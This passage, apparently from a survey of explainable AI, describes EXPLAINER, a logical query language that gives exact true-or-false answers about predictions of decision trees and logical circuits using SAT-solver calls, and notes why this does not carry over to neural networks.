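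Exact answers are feasible for simpler models. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) presents a query language for models with yes-or-no features. As in Symbolic XAI, users write logical questions, but the answers are true or false instead of numerical scores. A user can ask whether a set of features guarantees a prediction, or which features must change to alter it. For decision trees and some logical circuits, answering any given question takes a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula can be true. Finding the smallest sufficient set takes more calls, but the number grows only polynomially with the size of the model. These results require a fast way to check whether every completion of a partial input gets the same prediction, and neural networks generally don't have one.
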